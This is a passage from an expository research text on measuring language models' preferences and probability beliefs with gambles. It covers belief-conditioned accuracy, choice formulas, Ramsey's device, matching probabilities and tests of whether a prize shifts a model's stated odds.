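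If a single utility function determined both choices and prices, the bet with the higher utility would be chosen and priced higher. When the two measures disagree, there is no better reason to treat one as the true preference than the other. A researcher who grades gambles by the model's prices could then mark a choice wrong even though it matches the model's paired choices, and grading by paired choices could produce the opposite error. These results concern bets and give no reason to think that a model would price an egg above a watch. Disagreement is more likely for goods of similar value, such as a mug and a dozen eggs, so for those it makes sense to measure values in at least two ways and grade a gamble only where both give the same ranking.

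### Do the choices reveal values?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that paired choices reveal real value systems. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. A single utility scale fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices predicted 92.0% of the choices held out for testing, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. The scale's accuracy was higher for more capable models, with a correlation of about 0.76 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More capable models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their prizes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves.

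Consistency alone doesn't show that a model cares about anything, because a model that merely learned the usual human ranking would also be consistent. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the utilities of capable models resemble one another because the models share training text. But they argue that these utilities have far more structure than a simple bias and also guide behaviour. When they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

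Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, doubt that such rankings motivate models. They first reproduced the coherent preferences in seven models, and the resulting rankings predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Judges who did not know which outcome each entry was written for preferred the entry for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

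The models could do better work when asked, since entries written after a plea for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without one. The promised outcome also had some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no outcome attached. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a desire that drives behaviour.

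However, writing quality may be a poor measure of a model's preferences. Developers train assistants to write well regardless of who benefits, so a model could prefer one outcome and still work equally hard for both. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

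Models' choices can follow their preferences even when they are asked to choose at random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities and later pick at random between two of them for a group of friends. The correlation between GPT-5.5's picks and its ratings was 0.82, and fell to 0.14 when it could use a coin-flipping tool. The picks may partly reflect what the model thought best for the friends, since its ratings of what it preferred and what was best for them were closely related. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their maximum reasoning setting.

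In a smaller experiment, Betley and colleagues did find a link between preferences and effort. They asked models to send money with a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried. Models tried more often for recipients they had rated highly, with correlations from 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou and Ackerman had not tested the latest frontier models, and had acknowledged that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings.

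A test with gambles needs only a ranking that predicts which option a model will pick, whether or not models have desires. Evidence from both sides largely supports using a ranking this way, but the predictions are less reliable when the kind of task changes. Abels and colleagues found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off choice questions than in games. The value questions should therefore resemble the gamble as closely as possible. If the gamble is about what a user should do, the value questions should involve the same user, described in the same way, and the same goods.

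## Building gambles and marking the choices by the model's own values

Once a ranking reliably predicts which of two goods a model will pick, a researcher can make those goods the prizes in gambles and check whether the model's choices follow from the ranking. Tang and Kejriwal did this in 2022 in *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, and later took the watch and the egg from that experiment. The models they tested are long out of date, but the method they devised for marking choices is still useful, and the weaknesses of their bets help show how to build better ones.

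### The 2022 experiment

The four models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird, came out between 2018 and 2020 and do not write replies as chatbots do. Tang and Kejriwal therefore used multiple-choice questions. They paired the question with each possible answer, had the model score each pair, and took the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. Before the experiment, they trained all four models on about 73,500 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

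The value questions paired an expensive item with a cheap one, such as a car with a pen. In two of the four wordings, the model had to pick the true statement from three: that the car is more expensive, that the pen is more expensive, or that they have the same value. In the other two, it had to name the more expensive item or answer that they were the same. Each format had one version with the word "expensive" and one with "valuable".

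Each bet depended on a coin flip, whether a die landed on an even or odd number, or whether a playing card was red or black. The two outcomes were always equally likely. In a typical question, heads wins a car and tails loses a pen, and the model can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet.

The authors used different goods for training and testing, so that a model could not succeed by memorising answers. The training goods included gold, cameras, bread and newspapers. The authors used a small third set, which included the watch and the egg, to decide when to stop training. For the final test they paired each of a car, a house, a diamond, an airplane and a computer with each of a pen, paper, water, a slipper and a sock, which makes 25 pairs. They made four bets from each pair in each format by varying both the good on offer and the side that won it. In half of each format's 100 bets, the model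 could win the expensive item and lose the cheap one, so it should have bet on the winning side. In the other half it could win only the cheap item, so it should not have bet.

### Belief conditioned accuracy

Ordinary marking assumes that the model agrees that an airplane is worth more than a pen. Suppose that it ranks the pen higher. It is wrong about prices, but given that ranking, it makes sense for it to risk an airplane for the chance of a pen. Tang and Kejriwal introduced belief conditioned accuracy to give a model credit for such choices. The procedure has three steps:

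1. Ask the model which of the two goods is worth more.
2. Work out the best bet for someone with that ranking.
3. Mark the model's bet against that answer instead of the one based on market prices.

For a model that ranks the pen above the airplane, this reverses the answers:

| Bet | Right answer by market prices | Right answer by the model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Heads wins a pen, tails loses an airplane | Do not bet | Bet on heads |
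| Heads wins an airplane, tails loses a pen | Bet on heads | Do not bet |

The two scores are most informative together. Suppose a model ranks 20 of the 25 pairs in order of price and the other five in reverse, and always bets according to its own ranking. Its ordinary accuracy is 80% and its belief conditioned accuracy is 100%, so all its mistakes come from its values. A second model with the same rankings might always bet according to market prices. Its ordinary accuracy would be 100% and its belief conditioned accuracy 80%, so all its bets would be right, but they wouldn't always follow from the values it stated.

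A model could also answer that the two goods were worth the same. The paper gives no rule for marking its bets in that case.

### Good rankings, poor bets

Before training on value questions, the models ranked the goods no better than chance in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and wording. Some scores were far below the 33% expected from guessing. BigBird got all 25 questions wrong in one wording. Guessing would produce that result about once in 25,000 attempts, so BigBird must have preferred a wrong answer. After training, the models scored 92% to 100% on goods they had not seen in training.

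Tang and Kejriwal think such a small training set taught the models the format of the question, which let them use knowledge they already had, and doubt that it taught them what things cost. The journal version, published in 2023, adds a comparison with FastText, an older method that represents a text as an average of its word parts and so ignores word order. A simple classifier built on FastText scored 100% when it had to name the more expensive item, but only 32% and 28% when it had to pick the true statement. "Car is more expensive than pen" and "pen is more expensive than car" contain the same words, so FastText represents them identically. A model could pass two of the four wordings by associating certain words with expensive things. The four newer models also did well on the true statements, which requires using word order.

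Good rankings did not lead to good bets. The table gives the percentage of correct bets in the order coin, die, card.

| Model | Before value training, by market prices | Before value training, by own ranking | After value training, by either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43, 25, 42 | 42, 25, 27 | 50, 52, 50 |
| RoBERTa | 25, 47, 29 | 25, 43, 28 | 25, 25, 32 |
| DeBERTa | 49, 50, 48 | 53, 45, 47 | 44, 50, 47 |
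| BigBird | 35, 48, 37 | 39, 46, 35 | 25, 29, 48 |

Many of these scores are higher than the paper's 33% baseline for guessing. But the FastText classifier got 50% in every format by always answering "do not bet", which is the right answer to half of the questions. Only BERT (52%) and DeBERTa (53%) scored higher than that. A model that always bet on heads would score 25%. Several scores in the table are exactly 25% or 50%, so some of the models may have given the same answer whatever the goods were.

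### Did the models fail to use what they knew?

After value training, all four models ranked every test pair correctly in the wording they had practised, but none bet much better than a program that always refused. The models had never practised on bets, so they may have been unable to handle that type of question, rather than failing to use a value difference they had learned.

Tang and Kejriwal tested this by training the models on bets. The detailed scores in their appendix give these averages across the four models:

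| | Goods from training | New goods |
|---|---|---|
| Same format as in training | 98% | 96% |
| Different format | 76% | 72% |

New goods alone lowered the models' scores by about two points, while a new format alone lowered them by about 22, even though an even-odd die bet has the same odds and prizes as a coin flip. The poor bets therefore had more to do with the form of the question than with the goods.

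The scores in a new format also hint at what the models had learned. With the training goods, nine of the 24 scores were exactly 75%. A model would get this score by refusing all the bad bets and, on the good ones, always backing the same side. The models were indeed better at the bets they should refuse, perhaps because they could learn to recognise this type of question and give its fixed answer, whereas a good bet required working out which side won the expensive item.

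The experiment is therefore decent evidence that ranking goods and betting on them were separate skills in these models. It only weakly supports the claim that models have values they don't use when choosing bets, because a model that can't interpret a question about bets can't apply its values to it.

### Why the two measures agreed

Belief conditioned accuracy hardly differed from ordinary accuracy. Tang and Kejriwal attributed this to choosing goods so far apart in value that the models ranked them as the researchers did. They expected the two measures to diverge for goods closer in value, such as a silver ring and a platinum ring.

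This explanation works for the models after value training. They ranked every pair by price, so both measures used the same correct answers and had to give the same score. Before value training, the models ranked only about half of the pairs correctly in the same wording, so their scores need a different explanation. The better one is that their bets did not depend on the goods. A model that refuses every bet, for example, scores 50% whether its bets are marked by market prices or by any other strict ranking.

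Similar scores on the two measures can therefore mean either that the model shares our values or that it ignores values. We need the results of the value questions to tell which. The journal version no longer includes belief conditioned accuracy, perhaps because it had added so little, but the measure should be more informative for models whose rankings of goods are consistent and sometimes differ from market prices.

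### The unstated stake

The bets also relied on the unstated stake that later complicated the questions to ChatGPT. Let *H* be the value of the expensive item, *L* the value of the cheap one and *X* the stake. Under the rule in the main text, the coin delivers the win or the loss whichever side the bettor backs, so heads and tails have the same expected gain:

0.5*H* − 0.5*L* − 0.5*X* = 0.5(*H* − *L* − *X*)

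This contradicts the claim of Tang and Kejriwal that every question has one best answer. Under the rule in their appendix, only the backed side counts. If heads wins the expensive item and tails loses the cheap one, the expected gains are:

- Bet on heads: 0.5(*H* − *X*)
- Bet on tails: 0.5(−*L* − *X*)
- Do not bet: 0

The authors' answers come from the appendix rule. They assume that the stake *X* is at least *L* and at most 0.5(*H* − *L*), which for the watch and the egg means between $0.30 and $24.85. Betting on heads then has a positive expected gain and betting on tails a negative one. When the bettor can win only the cheap item, betting on the side that wins it has an expected gain of 0.5(*L* − *X*). This is negative if *X* is more than *L*, so not betting is best. If *X* equals *L*, betting on that side and not betting are equally good.

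But whether "do not bet" is correct now depends on the stake. If there is no stake and only the backed side counts, betting on heads to win a pen is a free chance of a pen. A model could not work this out from the question, and the problem affects half of the bets.

A better question describes a complete gamble and asks whether to accept it. A gamble that wins a pen on heads and loses an airplane on tails is clearly bad at market prices, without any need to specify a stake. A choice between two complete gambles, as in the mirrored bets that ChatGPT got wrong, also avoids the problem.

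### Setting the prize against the odds

In the journal version, Tang and Kejriwal acknowledged that they had used only even odds and goods of very different value. A model could therefore get every answer right without considering the odds, as with the coin questions to ChatGPT. Testing whether a model can weigh the prize against the odds requires pairing the better prize with worse odds.

Suppose that a model can have either a 1% chance of a $50 watch or a 90% chance of a dozen eggs, worth $3.60:

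0.01 × $50 = $0.50

0.90 × $3.60 = $3.24

The eggs are the better choice, and a model that picks the watch because it is the more valuable prize will get this wrong. Caution would not justify choosing the watch, since the eggs are also safer.

If every gamble were like this one, however, a model could get full marks by always choosing the likelier prize. The set also needs gambles in which the watch is worth the longer odds. Against a 90% chance of the eggs, the watch breaks even at a chance of 6.48%, so a 20% chance is well worth taking:

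| Chance of the watch | Chance of a dozen eggs | Expected values | Better option | The watch is better if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $25.00 and $1.80 | Watch | 1 dozen eggs |
| 90% | 50% | $45.00 and $1.80 | Watch | 0.56 dozen |
| 20% | 90% | $10.00 and $3.24 | Watch | 4.5 dozen |
| 1% | 90% | $0.50 and $3.24 | Eggs | 90 dozen |

A model that always picks the watch gets the last gamble wrong, and one that always picks the more likely prize gets the third wrong. If a set has equal numbers of these two kinds of gamble, a model with either habit scores 50% on them.

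A very poor user might reasonably prefer the eggs in the third gamble. But under Bernoulli's rule that utility is the logarithm of wealth, the user's total wealth would have to be only about $5. Researchers can rule out such cases by telling the model about the user's finances or by asking it to maximise expected value.

Ge and colleagues also took the sensible precaution of writing gambles that resembled the classic ones in behavioural economics without copying them, so that models were less likely to know the answers from their training text. The same risk applies to the watch and the egg, which have now appeared in several publications.

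### When a ranking is enough

The last column of the table comes from comparing the two expected utilities. If *v* is the utility of a prize compared with getting nothing, the watch is the better choice when

*v*(watch) / *v*(eggs) > P(eggs) / P(watch)

A ranking shows only whether the ratio on the left is more or less than one. This is enough to mark a gamble if the preferred good is at least as likely as the other, as in the first two rows, or if both options offer the same good at different odds. If the preferred good is less likely, marking the gamble requires an estimate of how much more the model values it.

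Belief-conditioned accuracy can be extended to amounts. One way is to find the sum of money that the model values as much as each prize. If it values the watch at $50 and the eggs at $3.60, it should take the eggs in the last gamble. If it values the watch at $400 instead, the 1% chance of winning it is worth $4.00, and the watch is the right choice by the model's own values.

Such estimates vary with the method of asking, so it is safer to mark only the gambles where every plausible estimate gives the same answer. Suppose the estimates for the watch range from 10 to 40 dozen eggs. Picking the watch in the last gamble is still a mistake, because the watch would have to be worth more than 90 dozen. But for a 4.5% chance of the watch against a 90% chance of the eggs, the threshold is 20 dozen, so neither answer is clearly wrong.

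In a related method, Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's utility for a lottery with the expected utility of its prizes. This measures how large an inconsistency is, whereas belief-conditioned accuracy only counts right and wrong answers. However, their utility scale is based on how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, which may not correspond to how much risk the model would accept to get the outcome it prefers.

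Ratings are a poorer basis for marking choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* asked models to rate how they would feel about gains and losses on a scale from −50 to 50. When Gemini 3 Flash rated each amount separately, it rated gains of £6 to £12 at about 50 and gains of £0.20 to £2 at about 38 on average. By those ratings, an even chance of £12 would be worth 25, less than a sure gain of about £1. Yet Gemini took the gamble in more than 94% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value. A researcher who used the ratings as utilities would have marked many of these sensible choices as mistakes. When two other models rated all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, so it helps to have a model compare the prizes directly.

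### A formula for value and probability

Marking can show that a model was wrong to choose the 1% chance of the watch, but not why. The model may value the watch at more than $324, which would make a 1% chance of it worth more than $3.24, or it may treat a 1% chance as if it were larger. Researchers can separate these explanations by fitting a formula to the model's choices across many gambles.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used a formula of this kind for choices between a sure sum *S* and a chance *p* of a larger sum *G*. The difference in subjective value between the gamble and the sure sum is

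Δ*U* = *w*(*p*) × *G*^ρ − *S*^ρ

where *w*(*p*) is the weight that the model's choices give to the probability *p*:

*w*(*p*) = exp(−β(−ln *p*)^α)

The logit formula then gives the probability of choosing the gamble:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τΔ*U* + *b*)))

The letters stand for numbers that the researchers estimate from the choices:

- ρ describes how utility grows with money. At 1, twice the money is worth twice as much. Below 1, each extra dollar counts for less.
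- α and β describe how choices respond to probability. When both are 1, *w*(*p*) equals *p* and there is no distortion.
- τ describes how strongly choices depend on the difference in value. A high τ means that the model almost always picks the option it values more.
- *b* is a general tendency to accept or refuse gambles, whatever they are worth.

We can apply the formula to goods by replacing *G*^ρ and *S*^ρ with the utilities of the watch and the eggs, and weighting the chance of the eggs too. For example, with α at 0.5 and β at 1, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.117 and a 90% chance has a weight of 0.723. The watch then counts for 0.117 × $50 = $5.85 and the eggs for 0.723 × $3.60 = $2.60. A model with these weights would choose the watch even though its prices for both goods are accurate.

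### Data that tell value from probability weight

A single gamble cannot separate the two explanations. Imagine one model that values the watch at $585 and weights probabilities correctly, and another that values it at $50 but has the distorted weights above. These are the sure sums that each would consider as good as a chance of the watch:

| Chance of the watch | Overvalues the watch | Overweights small chances |
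|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.85 | $5.85 |
| 50% | $292.50 | $21.75 |
| 100% | $585.00 | $50.00 |

The models are indistinguishable at a 1% chance but not at higher chances, because overvaluing the watch multiplies every sum by the same factor, while a distorted weight has different effects at different probabilities. The data therefore need to include the same prize at several probabilities and some choices between guaranteed goods, where probability plays no part. Including several prizes at each probability would also help check that the same weights fit all of them.

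Even this is not enough to separate β from ρ if every gamble has a single prize and otherwise pays nothing. Under the formula, the sure sum that is as good as a chance *p* of *G* is

*S* = *G* × exp(−(β/ρ)(−ln *p*)^α)

Only the ratio of β to ρ affects the answer. Suppose one model has a ρ of 0.5 and correct weights (β = 1), while another has a ρ of 1 and a β of 2, so it weights an even chance as 25%. Both would value an even chance of $50 at $12.50, and they would agree about every other gamble of this kind.

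Gambles with two prizes solve the problem. If the coin pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, and the weight left over from the larger prize goes to the smaller one, the first model values the flip at

(0.5 × √50 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ $26.18

and the second at

0.25 × $50 + 0.75 × $10 = $20.00

A similar difficulty arises with loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, which many choice formulas represent with a number. Ge and colleagues point out that researchers can't separate this number from the model's general sensitivity to differences in value if the gambles contain only losses. Both multiply the same quantity, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Ge and colleagues instead used one sensitivity for gains and another for losses. To measure loss aversion directly, researchers need gambles in which the model can either win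 or lose something, such as the original coin flip for the watch and the egg.

### Choosing gambles close to the break-even point

Gambles are most informative when the model finds the two options nearly equal in value. When all the possible outcomes were gains or all were losses, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* drew half of its sure sums from within 20% of the gamble's expected value. Another 30% came from within 50% of it, and the rest were easier choices that served as a check on attention. To compare the watch with a 90% chance of eggs, this means offering the watch at chances such as 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%, along with a few that make the choice easy, such as 1% and 20%.

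A model's values and weights are hard to estimate when it chooses very consistently. If a model always takes the eggs when the watch has a 6% chance and always takes the watch at 7%, its break-even point lies between the two, but many combinations of values and weights would fit. The study therefore interpreted its estimates of loss aversion only when the formula predicted fewer than 98% of a model's choices. Tak and colleagues also could not estimate loss aversion for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, when they prompted it to act out fear, because it rejected every gamble that could win or lose money.

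### Checking the fit first

A formula's fitted parameters tell us little about a model's attitude to risk if the formula predicts the model's choices badly. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) recommends checking the fit before interpreting the parameters, and compares many utility functions to do so. The values used for marking need the same check. Zhou and Ackerman required each of their rankings to predict at least 85% of held-out choices, and the least accurate predicted 88.9%.

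Some models fail such a check. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble in 31.9% of trials where it was worth more than the sure sum and in 22.8% where it was worth less. No formula fitted these choices well. GPT-4o mini took the gamble in 53.6% of trials where it was worth less, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that replacing a numerical probability with an equivalent verbal expression could change both a model's choices and the parameters fitted to them, even when the formula had fitted the original choices acceptably. Anyone who finds that a model overweights a 1% chance should check whether it still does so when the chance is described in words.

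These formulas are less necessary for newer models, at least when the prizes are sums of money. Tak and colleagues found that with reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at about the point where their expected values were equal. Its fitted weights were close to the stated probabilities and its ρ was close to 1. Ge and colleagues compared models with a simulated player that always maximises expected value. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with that player's at 0.86 to 1, while those of conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, correlated at below 0.5. These results don't show how the same models would choose between watches and eggs, because the questions supplied the value of every prize.

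A fitted probability weight can also differ from the model's belief about the probability. A model might correctly report a 1% chance when asked and still choose as if the chance were 12%. Or its estimate of the chance might itself rise to 12% because a watch is at stake. Both would produce a weight of 0.12, so telling them apart requires also asking the model for the probability.

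## Testing whether the prize changes the model's probabilities

Asking a model for the chance of winning shows whether it gets the odds right, but a single answer can't show whether the prize influenced it. A model that gives a parcel a 70% chance of arriving on time when the prize is a watch might say 60% when the prize is an egg. To find out, a researcher has to change only the prize and see whether the probability changes. The comparison should cover both the probability the model reports and the one its bets imply. Inferring a probability from bets requires a method that works without knowing how much the model wants the prize.

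### Ramsey's device

Frank Ramsey found such a method in the 1920s. Suppose that bet A pays a watch on heads and an egg on tails, while bet B pays an egg on heads and a watch on tails. If a model is indifferent between them, and *P* is the probability of heads it acts on, then

*P* × u(watch) + (1 − *P*) × u(egg) = *P* × u(egg) + (1 − *P*) × u(watch)

Moving everything to one side gives

(2*P* − 1) × (u(watch) − u(egg)) = 0

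As long as the model prefers one good to the other, the second bracket is not zero, so *P* must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the same derivation. The strength of the preference doesn't affect this result. With utilities of 10 and 1, both bets are worth 5.5 at even odds, and with utilities of 1,000 and 1, both are worth 500.5. If the model thought heads had a 60% chance, it would prefer bet A with either pair of utilities.

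Unlike the mirrored bets that ChatGPT got wrong, bets A and B offer the same two prizes on opposite sides of the coin, so indifference is the right answer.

However, a model whose choices didn't depend on the value of the goods would also be indifferent, and would pass the test for any event. One control replaces the coin with a die. One bet gives the watch on a 1 and the egg on any other roll, and the other bet does the reverse. A model that prefers the watch to the egg should clearly prefer the second bet. Each prize must also be equally desirable whichever way the event turns out, a condition Ramsey called ethical neutrality.

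On its own, the device identifies only events with a probability of one half. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) uses a lottery to extend it to other fractions. If an agent is indifferent about which of ten tickets it holds for the same prize, it treats them as equally likely to win. Exactly one ticket wins, so each has a chance of one tenth, and any three together have a chance of three tenths. A model might favour certain numbers, so a researcher can check that it is indifferent by offering it pairs of tickets.

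### Matching probabilities

Once the model treats the tickets alike, the lottery can serve as a ruler for other events. Suppose the model can either win a watch if a parcel arrives by Wednesday or win the same watch in a lottery with a known chance *q*. The loser gets nothing in both cases. The difference in expected utility between the two bets is

(P(arrives) − *q*) × (u(watch) − u(nothing))

This difference is zero only when *q* equals P(arrives). The chance at which the model is indifferent is its matching probability, which *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) defines the same way. The model's desire for the watch multiplies the difference, so it changes how much is at stake but not the matching probability.

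Distorted probability weights like those in the fitted choice formula also cancel out. A model that treats a 1% chance as 12% will do so for both the parcel and the lottery, as long as it weights known and estimated chances the same way.

That condition can fail if the model dislikes ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds themselves. For example, an agent might think the parcel's chance of arriving on time is between 50% and 70%, and judge every bet by the worst chance in that range. It would match a bet on arrival on time with a 50% lottery and a bet on late delivery with a 30% lottery. These matching probabilities total only 80%, so they can't both be its beliefs. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) describes matching probabilities as a common way of studying attitudes to ambiguity. Researchers who want to measure belief should therefore find the matching probabilities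 for both the event and its opposite, and check that they total about 100%.

### Swapping the prize

The test of prize independence repeats these measurements with a different prize:

1. Choose an event whose chance the model has to estimate, and write one description of it. For the parcel, this might cover the distance, the courier and the weather.
2. In fresh sessions, ask for the probability that the parcel arrives by Wednesday. Mention no prize in some sessions, a watch in others and an egg in the rest.
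3. Find the matching probability with a watch as the prize in both the bet and the lottery. Then do the same with an egg.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the prize paid if the parcel is late.
5. Repeat the whole test with other events and wordings.

Suppose that a model makes each choice between the parcel and the lottery 20 times, ten in each order, with these invented results:

| Winning tickets out of 100 | Chooses the parcel when the prize is a watch | Chooses the parcel when the prize is an egg |
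|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 18 |
| 50 | 19 | 15 |
| 60 | 16 | 10 |
| 70 | 10 | 5 |
| 80 | 4 | 2 |

The choices split evenly at 70 tickets for the watch and at 60 for the egg, so the matching probabilities are 70% and 60%. The choices also change more sharply for the watch, which is consistent with prize independence because the same difference in probability matters more when the prize is more valuable. Prize independence depends on where the choices split evenly. The ten-point gap between the prizes is about three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but one parcel and one prompt are too few for a general conclusion.

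The elicited probabilities help to explain the gap. In each cell below, the figure for the watch comes first:

| Elicited probability | Matching probability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | The prize does not affect the model's belief |
| 70%, 60% | 70%, 60% | The prize changes the belief, and the model acts on it |
| 60%, 60% | 70%, 60% | The prize changes how the model bets on the parcel, but not what it reports |
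| 70%, 60% | 60%, 60% | The prize changes only the report |

A shift of this size can lead a model to choose wrongly. A bet that pays a $50 watch if the parcel arrives is worth $30 if the probability of arrival is 60%, and $35 if it is 70%. A model that raised its estimate from 60% to 70% because the prize was a watch would therefore take the bet over a sure $32, even if its arithmetic was correct.

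Step 4 separates wishful thinking from more careful thinking. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability that the parcel will arrive on time when there is no prize. Wishful thinking might raise that to 70% when the model gets the watch if the parcel is on time, and lower it to 50% when it gets the watch if the parcel is late. If the watch leads the model to think more carefully instead, both answers should move in the same direction, perhaps to 65%. The prompt should also state that whoever offers the prize knows nothing about the parcel, since a generous offer might otherwise be evidence about whether it will be late.

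Coins and dice are poor choices for this test, because a model can recite their odds whatever the prize. In *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), 16 models estimated the chances of good and bad outcomes in everyday scenarios. Whenever the scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it.

### Wishful thinking and emotional prizes in people

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments that vary what people stand to gain from an event. In the standard experiment, people learn how many cards in a deck are marked, and drawing a marked card is good for some of them and bad for others. Some participants predict whether the next card will be marked, while others judge how likely that is. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, compared the results of such experiments and found a significantly larger bias towards the desired outcome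 in predictions than in judgements of likelihood. Many of the individual experiments on likelihood found no significant bias. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* suggests that people are often realistic about the odds, but when they have to guess, they tend to guess the outcome they want.

Card decks have known odds, which makes wishful estimates harder to defend, so Park, Windschitl and colleagues used a basketball game and an endurance race in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*. They led people to favour one contestant and showed them most of the contest before asking about the result. Predictions again favoured the preferred contestant more than likelihood judgements did, even when both questions had only two possible answers. In one of the race studies, the difference came from people whose favourite was the less likely winner.

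A model may therefore respond differently to "Will the parcel arrive?" and "How likely is the parcel to arrive?" If making the prize a watch changes its answer to the first question but not the second, the model may still have an accurate probability but lean towards good news when it has to answer yes or no.

Other experiments varied the emotional appeal of the prize. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When each prize had a 1% chance of being won, 70% did. Expected utility theory does not allow this reversal, because multiplying both utilities by 0.01 leaves their order unchanged. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggested that the weight people give to a probability depends on how much emotion the outcome arouses.

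The result has not held up well. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the question with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*. The kiss was chosen by 51% of people when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. *A shocking experiment* (2007), which used real electric shocks, also found that people weighted probabilities much as they had in earlier studies of money. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), an early GPT model chose the kiss in all 1,040 runs, whether the prize was certain or not, so its choices don't help settle the question.

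Even if the original result were sound, it would concern choices, not beliefs. The participants knew the chance was 1%, and could have believed it while giving it more weight when the prize was a kiss. A matching probability would not detect this effect, because the kiss would be the prize in both bets and the extra weight would cancel. Detecting it requires the fitted choice formula, with separate weights for each prize.

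### Experiments that come close

No published study appears to have tested whether swapping the prize changes a language model's probabilities, with household goods or any other prize. The closest is probably *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models choices between a sure number of tokens and a 50/50 gamble, and attached different consequences to the same tokens. The final total could determine how many extra computer processors the model would receive, how strongly its later answers would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person would get, at $10 a token.

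Eight of the nine models, all except GPT-5.6, changed their choices when the tokens had consequences. Of the 42 comparisons that passed the researchers' checks, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards the sure amount. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose for a person instead of itself, it switched to the sure amount 0.39 tokens earlier, and another 0.67 tokens earlier when the tokens were worth money.

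A consequence can therefore change how cautious a model is, but this does not show that it changes the model's probabilities. The prompt fixed the odds at 50%, and the researchers did not ask the models to estimate their chance of winning. The change in caution could reflect a different utility or a different attitude to risk, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate the two. The models could also be imitating people, since Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models copy people's preferences between prizes.

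*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a game by the same number. This should not change how a rational player acts, but it changed how often five commercial models cooperated. A player's choice in a game depends partly on what it expects the other player to do, so the larger payoffs might have changed the models' expectations, their preferences or their handling of the numbers.

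Cho and Koshiyama did measure probabilities, but they varied whether the question was about success or failure, not what anyone would win. They scored each model by adding its probabilities of success and failure and subtracting 100. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, which the researchers call optimistic, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones. But a positive score shows only that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, not that the model is too hopeful. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does one that gives success 40% and failure 70%. A prize swap should therefore keep the wording of the event identical for both prizes.

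### Whether reported probabilities explain choices

The elicited half of the prize swap is useful only if the number the model reports is related to how it chooses. Yamin and colleagues worked out how to test this without assuming anything about the model's utilities, except that they exclude a trivial case in which beliefs make no difference. The model may choose somewhat randomly, as long as it tends towards actions with higher expected utility. If such a model reports its real belief, two conditions must hold.

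One is sufficiency. Among patients to whom the model gives the same probability of disease, its decisions should not help predict who is ill. Suppose the model reports 30% for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. It diagnoses the disease in 50 of them and clears the other 50. If 25 of the patients it diagnosed are ill but only 5 of those it cleared are, then it used information that the 30% left out, and the reported probability fails this test even though it is accurate on average.

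The other condition is monotonicity. As the reported probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill. Researchers can test this without knowing those values in advance, by grouping the cases by reported probability and checking whether any single set of relative values would make the choices shift the right way from each group to the next. The test needs monotonicity as well because a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would satisfy sufficiency.

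Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks were to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions, and the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

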